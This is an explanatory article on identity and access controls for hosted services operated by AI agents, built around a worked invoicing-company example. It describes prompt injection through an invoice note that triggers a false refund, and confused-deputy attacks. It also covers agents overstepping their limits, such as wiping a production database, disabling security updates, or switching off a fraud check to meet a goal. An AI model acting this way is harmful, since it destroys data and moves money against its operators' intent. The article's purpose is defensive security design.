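# Identity and privileged-access controls for hosted services operated by AI agents

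## Hosted services, privileged accounts and AI operators

A hosted service is software that its operator runs on servers and customers use over a network, such as an email, payroll or invoicing program that opens in a web browser. The operator's staff run the service mostly by signing in to accounts that let them change code, repair data, move money and alter settings. AI agents now do some of this work. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, and they need accounts just as employees do. Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that covers who holds these accounts, how they prove it and what each account lets them do.

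### Basic terms

An identity is a person, program or agent that a system can recognise and give permissions to. Authentication checks that whoever presents an identity is entitled to use it, usually with a password, a code from a phone or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. Either can fail without the other. For example, a properly authenticated employee may have far too many permissions, or an account with tightly limited permissions may have a widely known password. Many companies leave authentication to an identity provider, a system that signs users in and confirms their identity to other systems. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "support" or "billing", which the operator assigns as a whole.

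After sign-in, a service opens a session, a period during which it treats requests from that browser or program as coming from the same identity, without asking for the password each time. Programs commonly present an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service within stated limits until it expires. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that neither a static API key nor a bearer token proves who is using it.

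A privileged account is one that can change the service, its data, its security settings or other accounts' permissions. Staff normally use such accounts by remote access, connecting from outside through a web console, a private network link or a remote desktop. Almost all administration of a hosted service is remote, so an attacker may be able to use a stolen credential as easily from another continent as from the office.

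Agents require a few finer distinctions. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "authority" for all the resources an identity may reach and effects it may produce, and "permission" for one specific allowed operation. A "grant" passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An "approval" is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. They also distinguish the tools an agent is able to call from the operations it is allowed to perform, which people can easily treat as the same when they set up an agent in a hurry.

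### An invoicing service

A small company that sells invoicing software over the web might depend on six systems. The identity provider signs everyone in. The cloud account controls the rented servers that run the software. The production database holds customers' live invoices, and its backups hold earlier copies. The code repository stores the software's source code, and the payment processor moves money. The domain registrar holds the registration of the company's web address, and anyone who controls the company's account there can redirect its customers and email.

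Four people and three agents work on the service.

| Identity | Work | Systems it uses after sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Manages staff accounts, suppliers and security settings | All of them |
| Engineer | Writes code and repairs faults | Code repository, cloud account, production database |
| Support worker | Answers customers and corrects invoices | Customer records, payment processor |
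| Contractor | Redesigns the invoice templates over three months | Code repository |
| Support agent | Answers messages, looks up invoices, issues small refunds | Customer records, payment processor |
| Deployment agent | Tests finished code and releases it to customers | Code repository, cloud account |
| Incident agent | Watches for faults at night and repairs them | Cloud account, production database, backups |

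The administrator's accounts are clearly privileged, but so are several that a company might overlook. The deployment agent has no access to the database but decides which code runs against it, and the incident agent can overwrite live invoices with old ones.

### Four failures

If a thief finds the incident agent's API key in a log file, the cloud account will carry out the thief's commands because the key is valid. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that agents add to the exposure by carrying them across networks and tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government agencies issued together in May 2026, says the danger grows when an organisation shares a key among several agents or never changes it. It adds that detection tools look for departures from normal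 behaviour, so a thief using a trusted agent's identity may go unnoticed for some time.

In a second kind of failure, an agent misuses its own permissions. It may misread a request, or follow an instruction literally in a way that causes harm. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions a real case, in which an AI agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds. A person watching the screen could not have stopped it in time. Only a limit set before the first command, or a backup the agent could not reach, would have helped.

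Administrators can also lose access themselves. The identity provider may have an outage, the administrator's phone may break, or the incident agent may respond to a suspected intruder by disabling every administrator account. If the cloud account accepts sign-ins only through the identity provider, nobody can reach the systems that need repair. Stricter sign-in rules make theft harder but lockouts more likely, so operators keep break-glass access, which is emergency access for when normal sign-in fails.

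Finally, access can remain after it is no longer needed. A contractor's repository account may still work months after the contract ends, or a company may replace its support agent but leave the old agent's key able to issue refunds. With agents, this can also happen within a single task. Zhou and Zhang describe a second agent that continues working after the first has changed its plan, and a queued message that is sent after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Leftover access also contributes to the other failures, since a thief could steal a forgotten key or an agent could find and use it.

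### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider can also manipulate an agent into misusing its permissions, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has read as one body of text, with no dependable barrier between instructions and information. An attacker may type the text to the agent directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page, email or file that the agent will later read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe phishing emails that covertly target an email-monitoring agent, with text that induces it to download malware.

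At the invoicing company, a customer could write in an invoice's notes field that the account is due a refund for the past year and that support staff have already approved it. The support agent reads the note while answering an unrelated question and sends the refund.

Customers' messages are supposed to affect what a support agent does, so forbidding the agent to act on what it reads would not work. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as separating information that may influence a decision from information that confers authority. A customer's note can be evidence that an invoice is wrong, but it cannot approve a refund, however official it sounds. The model alone cannot reliably keep the two kinds of information apart. Filters for malicious instructions are worth having, but the agencies say only that strong input controls can partially mitigate such risks.

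The refund is an example of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone induces a trusted program to use its authority for a person who lacks it. The payment processor checks that the refund request comes from the support agent and that the agent may issue refunds. Authentication and authorisation both work as designed, but the money still goes to someone with no right to it because neither check covers the person the agent is acting for.

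Prompt injection is one way to turn an agent into a confused deputy, but there are simpler ways. In one scenario in the joint guidance, an organisation has given a patching agent broad permission to write to the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The request contains no hidden text. It works because the agent has a permission that the insider lacks. In another scenario, a procurement agent has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log shows a trusted agent taking authorised actions, which delays discovery of the attack.

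Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports NIST's view that preventing a confused deputy requires combining several controls: recorded delegation, minimal permissions, rules kept outside the agent, and deterministic access decisions.

### Permissions without a fixed route

Companies have given programs privileged accounts for decades. A conventional deployment script performs the same operations every time, so an engineer can read it and grant exactly the permissions it needs. An agent receives a goal and chooses its operations as it works. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Either method produces the report, but sending the records discloses them to another party, and permission to read records does not necessarily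 include permission to share them.

The incident agent has more dangerous choices. The company let it restore backups in case the database was corrupted, and change settings so that it could add servers during busy hours. If the service is only slow one night, the agent could restart a server, as the engineer would have done. It could also restore yesterday's backup and lose a day of invoices, or change settings to switch off a fraud check that takes up computing time. The company granted each permission for one purpose, but the agent can use it for others. If the service is fast again by morning, the agent has met its goal and would pass a test that checked only the result.

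Narrower permissions reduce the danger but do not remove it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities, or find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more privileges. Narrow permissions can also hinder an agent that investigates faults, because it needs enough access to look in places nobody thought of beforehand. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task requires, when nobody can fully predict the required actions.

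Permissions that were tolerable because a sensible person held them need to be reviewed when an agent takes over the job. Human engineers also improvise, and companies have long trusted them with broad access. Fisher and Galluzzo describe many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. But an engineer would normally hesitate before deleting a day of customers' invoices to fix a slow server, and would seldom follow instructions written on an invoice. An agent can also act much faster and on a larger scale.

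### Official advice and actual use

The joint guidance is cautious about which jobs AI agents should be given. Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, they published it on 1 May 2026 as their first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, with over 100 recommendations. It is intended for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mainly concerns agents built on large language models. It covers design, development, deployment and daily operation.

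The agencies advise that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation should begin with clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's access in stages. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, it should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to be done at all.

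A strict reading would rule out most of the invoicing company's plans. The support agent could draft replies to general questions, but refunds and customer records are sensitive. The deployment agent changes the code that every customer depends on, and the incident agent can overwrite the production database.

Organisations are nevertheless adopting agents for those kinds of work. NIST lists customer service, enterprise security and software development among the uses. Booth and colleagues proposed to study agents that take security actions as well as recommend them, and agents in automated software-release pipelines. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk abstract, adds cybersecurity operations. NIST's account rests on public comments and conversations with companies, so it is good evidence that such deployments exist, but not of how common they are.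 The six agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The guidance limits agents to low-risk work, but it also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones. These measures would have little use if everyone kept agents to low-risk work. The sensible reading is that low-risk work is the default, and that an operator who goes beyond it becomes responsible for applying the stricter controls. The invoicing company has taken on that responsibility because its agents refund money and release code.

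NIST starts from existing deployments and looks for ways to make them safer. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, took comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and received over 600 responses. The paper proposed to concentrate on agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The centre has since decided to look at consumer uses as well, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. On 27 October, the centre's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten tenets. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable.

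The project has not yet produced a tested design. In November 2026 the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The laboratory demonstrations and the practice guide, with worked examples and build details, are still to come, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For now, operators already running agents have to assemble their controls from general-purpose standards and practices, most of them designed for human staff and conventional software.

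## Listing every identity and its owner

An operator cannot limit or remove an account that nobody remembers. Access control therefore starts with an identity inventory, a maintained list of every identity with its credentials, permissions, purpose and owner. The inventory needs to include machine identities (programs, scripts and agents) as well as staff, because machine identities usually far outnumber people. *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a ratio of 109 to one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found a ratio of 144 to one.

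### Finding the accounts

The identity provider is the easiest place to begin. Its export lists the staff accounts, their groups and the applications that accept its sign-ins. The invoicing company's other systems may also have local accounts, which people and programs sign in to directly. Common examples are the cloud account's original owner login and the database's built-in admin account. The administrator therefore needs a separate export from the cloud account, the database, the code repository and each outside service, including the payment processor and the domain registrar. Test copies of these systems need separate exports too.

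Many credentials do not appear in a list of accounts. The engineer may have created a personal token for the repository, and a script may use an API key made years ago. Most services can list the keys they have issued, but not where people have copied them. A secret scanner, a program that looks for strings resembling keys, can search the source code, its earlier versions, configuration files and logs. The inventory should record each key's identifier and date of last use but not the key itself, so that someone who steals the inventory does not also get the keys.

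Application consents are also easy to miss. OAuth, an open standard, lets an application reach someone's data with a token instead of a password. A user who connects a calendar tool to their email consents once, and the tool may keep its access long after the user stops using it. Administrators can usually list these consents in the identity provider and the repository.

The administrator can check the exports against access logs, which may reveal a working token from a forgotten system but don't show credentials that nobody has used recently. The administrator then joins the records, preferably by the permanent identifier that each system assigns, since names and email addresses change. This may show that several accounts belong to one person.

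Agents that share a credential are harder to list. If a reporting script and the support agent use the same payment key, they appear to the payment processor as a single identity, and matching cannot separate them. Otsuka and colleagues quote a figure of only 21.9% of organisations treating agents as independent identities. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials borrowed from people. These organisations have to give their agents separate credentials before they can list them properly.

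The administrator next finds an owner for each identity. They have to repeat the whole exercise on a schedule and after events such as a departure or the launch of a new agent.

### An old test account at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that intruders had read some of its corporate email after getting in through a test account. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group. In late November 2023, the group had begun a password spray, trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) adds that the group made few attempts and sent its traffic through home internet addresses to avoid detection. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, an organisation's separate area within a cloud service. The account lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the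 password.

The intruders then found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them. They used the test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They took messages and attachments from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff.

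Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January and at first had no evidence that the group had reached source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. The stolen email also included correspondence between US federal agencies and Microsoft, according to *ED 24-02* (2024), a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

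Microsoft did not state in any of its reports whether the test application was in an inventory, so we can't know whether a better inventory would have prevented the intrusion. An inventory limited to production systems would have missed the first account the intruders compromised. A review of application consents in the corporate environment could have found the test application and led someone to question its access. Comparing live identities with approved ones could also have exposed the intruders' new applications and user account. About six weeks passed between the start of the password spray and its detection, so a weekly comparison would have provided several chances to find these new identities, while a quarterly one might have provided none.

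Microsoft afterwards advised other organisations to audit the privileges of all their identities and to look hardest at those that are unknown or no longer in use. It also said that its current policies would require multifactor authentication on a similar test tenant.

### What a record contains

A useful record has enough detail for someone other than its author to decide whether the access should continue.

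| Field | Person | Service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Staff number and account identifiers | Account identifier in each system | Agent identifier and that of its template |
| Purpose | Job and reason for any privileged access | Program it runs and what depends on it | Assigned task and its limits |
| Owner of record | Manager | Named engineer | Named person who can stop the agent |
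| Credentials | Sign-in and recovery methods | Keys, their location and last change | Keys or tokens, and whom the agent acts for |
| Permissions | Roles in each system | Roles in each system | Roles in each system |
| Version | None | Software version | Model, instructions and software versions |
| Tools | None | Systems it calls | Tools and data sources it can use |
| Parent | Employer, for a contractor | Program that created it | Agent or person that launched it |
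| End date | End of contract or next review | Retirement or next review | End of task or next review |
| Last seen | Last sign-in | Last use | Last action |

The record includes an agent's model version because a new model may choose different actions with the same permissions. The model's name is not enough to identify the agent, since the support agent and the incident agent could use the same model for very different jobs. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model from the configured agent, which also has instructions, tools and credentials. Someone can rewrite an agent's instructions without touching its account, so the record should include a hash of them, a short code that changes whenever the text does.

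Commercial registries contain some of these fields. In Microsoft's training exercise *Discover and Govern Agents*, an agent's overview includes its description, version, publisher, type, platform and date of last update. The overview does not include a parent agent or an end date, so an operator may have to record those elsewhere.

The owner of record is the named person who is responsible for an account and must approve keeping it. A team should not be listed as the owner, because each member can assume that another has checked the account. At the invoicing company, the support worker could own the support agent and the engineer could own the other two. An employee should own the contractor's account, because the contractor will leave first. An agent should not own another agent, because an attacker who manipulated the parent agent could make it approve whatever its sub-agents did.

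Agents often remain after their creators have left. Microsoft says its registry identifies ownerless agents, and administrators can assign them a new owner. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 admins can now reassign ownerless Copilot agents* (2026) describes rules that automatically transfer these agents to the former owner's manager. This gives the operator someone to contact, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. A sensible operator would give the new owner a deadline to confirm the agent's purpose and permissions, and start removing the agent if the owner misses it.

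### Comparing the registry with live identities

Reconciliation compares the registry, which lists approved identities, with a scan of the identities that exist. Both lists must use the same unit. If the registry has one entry per person and the scan has one per account, two of an engineer's three accounts will look unregistered.

Suppose the invoicing company's registry has 22 entries: four people, three agents, and 15 service accounts and connected applications. A scan finds 27 live identities, of which 20 match entries in the registry. Treating the lists as sets gives three groups:

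- In both sets: 20.
- Live but unregistered: 27 − 20 = 7.
- Registered but not live: 22 − 20 = 2.

Comparing only the totals would suggest five discrepancies, but there are nine. If the scan had found 22 identities, the totals would have agreed even with several unmatched identities on each side.

The administrator should find out who created the seven unregistered identities, when each was last active and what each can change. Two might be service accounts from an old version of the product, one a test user, and one an application that the contractor connected to the repository. Another might be a script that produces the monthly accounts, and the last two might be sub-agents of the incident agent. The script probably needs an owner and a registry entry, while the administrator should probably remove the old service accounts and the test user. If nobody claims a privileged identity, the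 administrator should suspend it immediately and keep its logs. Suspension is easier to reverse than deletion if the identity turns out to be needed.

Two identities are in the registry but not in the scan results. In each case, either someone removed the account without updating the registry, or the scan missed it. The administrator should check the system itself before closing the record. Suppose the company deleted one of them, an email-sending account, in the spring. Its record should stay in an archive, because investigators may later find the account's name in old logs. The other belongs to the payment processor, whose export failed during the scan. That account is still live, so the corrected count of known live identities is 28, and the export needs repair.

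The 20 matches also need checking, since a match means only that an identity is on both lists. Its owner may have left, an engineer may have gained an administrator's role, or an agent may have a new model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly for drift.

Reconciling the two lists cannot reveal an identity that is missing from both. A forgotten account with an outside supplier might appear in neither, though the company's card statements could show continuing payments for it.

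### What surveys show about inventories

Surveys suggest that many organisations have poor control of their machine identities. *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) presents one such survey by SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Respondents ranged from security engineers to senior executives, 85% were in the United States, and the largest group worked for organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a sample of over 500. According to SANS Institute's outline, the questions covered the frequency of identity attacks, the speed of response, sign-in methods, least privilege, and the management of machine identities and AI agents.

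SANS reports that 76% of organisations had seen growth in machine identities and that 73% were deploying AI agents or automations that need credentials. The second figure also counts ordinary automations, so it does not show how many organisations use agents. No single control on them, such as approvals or audit trails, was used by more than 40% of organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 5% did not know whether they were running agents.

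SANS's widely repeated figure that 92% of organisations fail to rotate, or replace, most of their machine credentials every 90 days seems too high. The 92% appears to be everyone outside the 8% that SANS says rotate more than 75%, but an organisation that rotates 60% also rotates a majority. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, reports that 59% rotate fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine adds that 15% do not know their rate. If these were separate answers, about 18% rotate between half and three-quarters, and 59% is the safer figure.

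ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that organisations often leave keys unchanged for fear of breaking the programs that use them. A record of which programs use each key would make replacing it less risky.

The main weakness of such surveys is that people can report only what they know about. Someone at the invoicing company could describe the 22 registered identities but not the seven others. An organisation that never looks for unknown accounts may report fewer problems than one that does. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), a vendor's survey, 51% reported gaps in discovering identities in cloud infrastructure, but only 21% reported them in AI-related environments. The lower figure may mean that organisations have better oversight of AI, or that they have not looked for gaps there.

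Surveys on similar subjects also produce very different results. In the SANS survey, 55% reported an identity attack that led to unauthorised access in the past year. Security Management reports a figure of 71% for identity-related breaches, from a survey of 5,000 people by the security company Sophos, and Palo Alto Networks found nine in ten. The samples and questions differed, so none of these is a dependable rate for organisations in general. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) also found that 34% regularly "rotate or audit" machine identities. That figure cannot be compared with SANS's figures for rotation alone.

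Funding can also be a concern. Greene says that sponsors paid for the SANS research but had no role in its design, data collection or analysis. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 383 professionals in 2025. Oasis Security, which sells identity products, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Even an independent survey of this kind could not show that keeping an inventory reduces intrusions. That would require comparing intrusion records from similar organisations with and without an inventory.

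### Short-lived agents and sub-agents

An agent may start other agents to do parts of its task, and the joint guidance warns that the agent's operators will not always see this. Suppose the incident agent starts five sub-agents at 3 a.m. to read five logs, and each finishes in four minutes. The next day's scan would find none of them, and having an administrator register each one would take longer than the work itself.

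In such cases it is better to register the template, the approved configuration from which the sub-agents start. The template's record names an owner and sets the model, instructions, tools, maximum permissions and lifetime, and how many instances can run at once. The system that launches each instance gives it a unique identifier and logs its template, parent, task, start and end. Reconciliation then uses that log as well as the scan to check that every instance came from a registered template and that none has run past its maximum lifetime.

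Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. Workload identity, which running software proves with cryptographic keys, can tell these instances apart without enrolling each one separately. The issuing system checks properties of the running process before giving it a credential.

An instance needs its own registry entry if it differs from its template or will last beyond the task. This includes a sub-agent that receives an extra permission, keeps a memory between tasks or continues after its parent has stopped. An agent that runs for weeks also needs an entry, because its owner will have to review it like any other account.

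The joint guidance advises developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. Registering templates can meet that standard if every instance gets its own key and the launching system records it before the first request. Five sub-agents sharing their parent's key would not meet the standard, and the logs could not show which of them had done what.

### Registries that control access

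The six agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorised roles, and periodically reconciling it with the live agents. They also recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry. Otherwise, the invoicing company could delete the support agent's entry from a spreadsheet, and the payment processor would still accept the agent's key.

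Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing an organisation's agents, does this only in part. Announcing it in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) said administrators would be able to quarantine unsanctioned agents so that users could not discover them. The product became generally available in May 2026. Its registry lists agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, with their data sources and permissions. Microsoft's *Require Users to Register Agents in Agent 365 Registry Before Use* advises organisations to register agents from other companies' platforms too, warning that unregistered agents may operate without governance. Leaving an agent off the list therefore does not in itself stop it from working.

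*The Agent Registry*, a guide from the security company Semperis, describes Microsoft's registry as the inventory and Entra Agent ID, a separate Microsoft system, as the layer that handles identity and access. Microsoft says the registry's block action prevents any user from using the agent, but that is different from cancelling the agent's own keys.

For agents that run on employees' own computers, Microsoft (2026) describes using its Defender and Intune products to find OpenClaw, a popular agent program, on Windows devices. Intune policies, rather than the registry, then block the common ways of running it. The registry shows what Defender and Intune have found.

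In one case, registration determined whether an agent could keep working. Microsoft told customers in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that agents registered only through an older interface would stop functioning unless someone registered them again before 15 June 2026. Under such a rule, a missed administrative deadline could disable an agent that a business relied on.

A registry of identities limits authority only where access depends on being listed. An operator can test this by creating a harmless identity, leaving it out of the registry and having it send a request to each system. Any system that accepts the request does not depend on the registry. The operator can then remove a registered test identity and measure how long it continues to work. If a system checks the registry only when it issues an access token, the identity may keep working until the token expires. Checking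 the registry on every request would block the identity the next time it sends one.

The invoicing company cannot change how the payment processor checks keys, but it could require all its agents' payment requests to pass through a gateway, a program that would hold the payment key and reject requests from any agent missing from the registry. This would work only if no agent had its own copy of the key.

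A registry that controls access becomes a privileged system itself. Anyone who can add an entry can admit an agent, so the incident agent should be able to start sub-agents from approved templates but not approve new templates. If the registry fails, every system that depends on it may reject legitimate agents, and the operator will need emergency access.

Even a strictly enforced registry would not have prevented the false refund that a customer obtained by writing instructions on an invoice. The support agent and its key were both registered, and the agent's role allowed refunds.

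## Working out what each role can change

An inventory records which roles each identity holds, but a role's name does not reliably show what the role can do. People name a role after the job they have in mind, then give it more permissions than the job requires or add others later. The names software companies give to permissions can also mislead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, used public documentation to work out which operations each permission allows in ten popular applications. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" allows fewer kinds of operation than "events.public.readonly", although its name sounds broader. In Outlook, "Mail.ReadWrite" does not include everything that "Mail.Read" allows.

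An operator therefore needs a role-to-effect mapping, which records the changes each role can cause, directly or through other roles. At the invoicing company, the cloud account shows a role only as "deployment", and a more useful entry would be "can delete every customer's invoices".

### Calculating effective permissions

Effective permissions are what an identity can do once the system has combined all the rules that apply to it. To work these out, the administrator first collects the grants made to the identity itself and those that come from its groups and roles. A resource can also have its own list of who may use it, as a shared folder does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors name unintended role inheritance as one way agents get excessive access.

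The administrator then applies the restrictions. An explicit denial forbids an operation even if another rule allows it. An upper limit grants nothing, but an identity cannot use any permission outside it. For an identity p:

direct(p) = (grants(p) ∩ limit(p)) − denials(p)

Suppose a role has grants to release code, restart servers, change billing details and delete databases. If its upper limit leaves out billing and a denial forbids deleting databases, it can only release code and restart servers. Cloud providers combine grants, limits and denials differently, so the administrator has to follow the provider's own rules. In Amazon's cloud, for example, a grant attached to a resource can sometimes take effect despite an identity's upper limit.

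Next come the indirect privilege paths. One identity can reach another if it can switch to that identity's role, read its key, reset its password, or replace the code or instructions it runs. The administrator lists everything that p can reach in this way, then everything those identities can reach, and continues until no new ones appear. The result is:

effects(p) = the union of permitted effects over every identity reachable from p

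Here p counts as reachable from itself. Restrictions on p do not apply to the other identities, because a system checks each request against the identity that sends it.

Finally, the administrator translates operations into effects, which is easy for some tools and hard for others. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for the four built-in tools of Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. One tool reads files and two change them. The fourth runs any command on the computer, and the paper can classify it only as "execute". Its effects depend on which files, keys and network connections that computer has, so the administrator has to account for all of them.

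The formula treats every route as either open or closed. It leaves out how difficult the route is and whether it works only at certain hours or with someone's approval, so it usually overstates the danger. It also assumes that the routes stay the same, although an identity that can change permissions can create new ones. The administrator should treat such an identity as already having any permission it could give itself.

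The formula can also miss effects that require permissions from two identities. One account may be able to download encrypted backups while another can use the decryption key. Neither account alone can read the invoices, but an agent with access to both can. To catch such cases, the administrator should pool the permissions before working out their effects. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar analysis for a company's agents at the design stage, to find combinations of permissions that call for a redesign or an approval step.

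Agents add less certain routes, because one identity may influence another just by writing text that the other reads. That is how the invoicing company's customer turned the support agent into a confused deputy. A cautious administrator would include these routes too. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. Other agents later began to rely on its output and trust its actions, so the attacker who took over one of its tools could have influenced them as well. The original review could not have included those routes because they did not yet exist.

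### The deployment agent's indirect powers

The invoicing company's deployment agent can read the code repository, run tests, release a new version, roll back to an old one and restart servers. The administrator has explicitly denied it permission to delete the production database. Judging by its direct permissions alone, the worst it could do is take the service down for a while.

However, the code that the agent releases runs under other identities. The invoicing application uses its own identity to read and change invoices, email them to customers, and take or refund card payments. An update job, which runs at each release under the database administrator's role, adjusts the database's structure to suit the new version. The release system accepts any code the agent sends for either program.

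The agent can therefore replace the update job with code that deletes the database. The database carries out the command because it comes from an identity with the database administrator's role. The denial has no effect because it applies only to requests from the deployment agent. The agent can reach three identities, including its own, and the table sorts their combined effects into five classes.

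| Effect class | Directly | By replacing code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Source code and test results | Every customer's invoices |
| Reversible change | Release or withdraw a version, restart servers | Alter invoices that a backup can restore |
| Irreversible change | None | Delete the database, losing all invoices since the last backup |
| Outside disclosure or payment | None | Email invoices to an outsider, refund payments |
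| Change of authority | None | Create database accounts and give them permissions |

Disclosure and payment need their own class because a backup cannot undo them. A bank may return a payment, but no one can take back a customer list once an outsider has seen it. Changes of authority need a separate class because they can lead to any of the other effects later. For example, a database account created by the deployment agent would keep working even after the administrator corrected the agent's role.

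The contractor, who can write to the code repository, has many of the same powers. If the deployment agent releases any code that passes its tests, the contractor can reach the application and the update job through that agent.

### Redesigning the role

Denying the deployment agent more permissions would not help, because the harmful requests come from other identities. The company has to close the routes to those identities or reduce their permissions.

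It could first let only the engineer release the update job's code. It could also replace the database administrator's role with one that can add tables and columns but cannot delete anything, read invoices or create accounts. The deployment agent would then reach only itself and the application. It could no longer delete the database or create database accounts, but through the application it could still overwrite recent invoices, email them to outsiders and refund payments.

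Those effects are harder to remove, because releasing the application's code is the agent's job. The company can let the agent release code without letting it choose the code. The engineer would approve each version and sign it with a key that the agent does not have, and the release system would reject anything without a valid signature. The agent would then reach only itself, and the table's last column would be empty. The contractor would lose the same route, as long as the engineer read the changes before signing.

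The agent could still return the service to an old signed version with a known security fault, so the release system should accept only the current version and the one before it. The agent could also keep customers out by repeatedly restarting the servers. Tests run code that nobody has approved yet, so if the test computer holds a key to the production database, anyone who can submit code for testing can use that key.

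A redesign can be more detailed for agents that call tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent asks the tool to do, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The invoicing company could show its support agent the refund tool only during billing queries and limit each refund to the amount the customer paid. It could also remove card details from the payment processor's replies and give no refund permission to a sub-agent that drafts messages.

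The company's agent software may not make these checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they restrict which tools an agent has, but do not by default authorise each call. A support agent with a refund tool could refund any amount to anyone, unless the company or the payment processor added a limit. Very tight rules can also wrongly refuse requests, cause delays and burden users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these problems alongside the attacks that a design prevents.

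### What policy analysers can check

A larger company may have thousands of permission rules, too many to combine by hand. Cloud providers offer policy analysers, programs that read the rules and work out who can do what. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer translates rules into logical formulas and uses an automated solver to check, for example, whether any request from outside the organisation could satisfy them. Because the solver covers every possible request, it can find access that nobody has ever used. Google's Policy Analyzer can include the access a person would gain by impersonating a service account, which is one kind of indirect path. BloodHound, a tool popular with security testers, maps the routes by which one account in a Microsoft directory could take over another.

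The invoicing company could use such tools to find every identity that can delete the production database or replace code running under a powerful role. It should repeat these checks whenever someone changes a role.

Policy analysers can assess only the rules and systems they can read. The cloud provider's analyser would not cover permissions inside the payment processor, a key that an engineer had copied to a laptop, or the application's own logic. In the cloud account, the invoicing application is a single identity that may change every invoice. The application's code determines whether a customer can change only their own invoices. In 2026, agents caused damage through both a stray key and a missing check of this kind.

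### The PocketOS deletion

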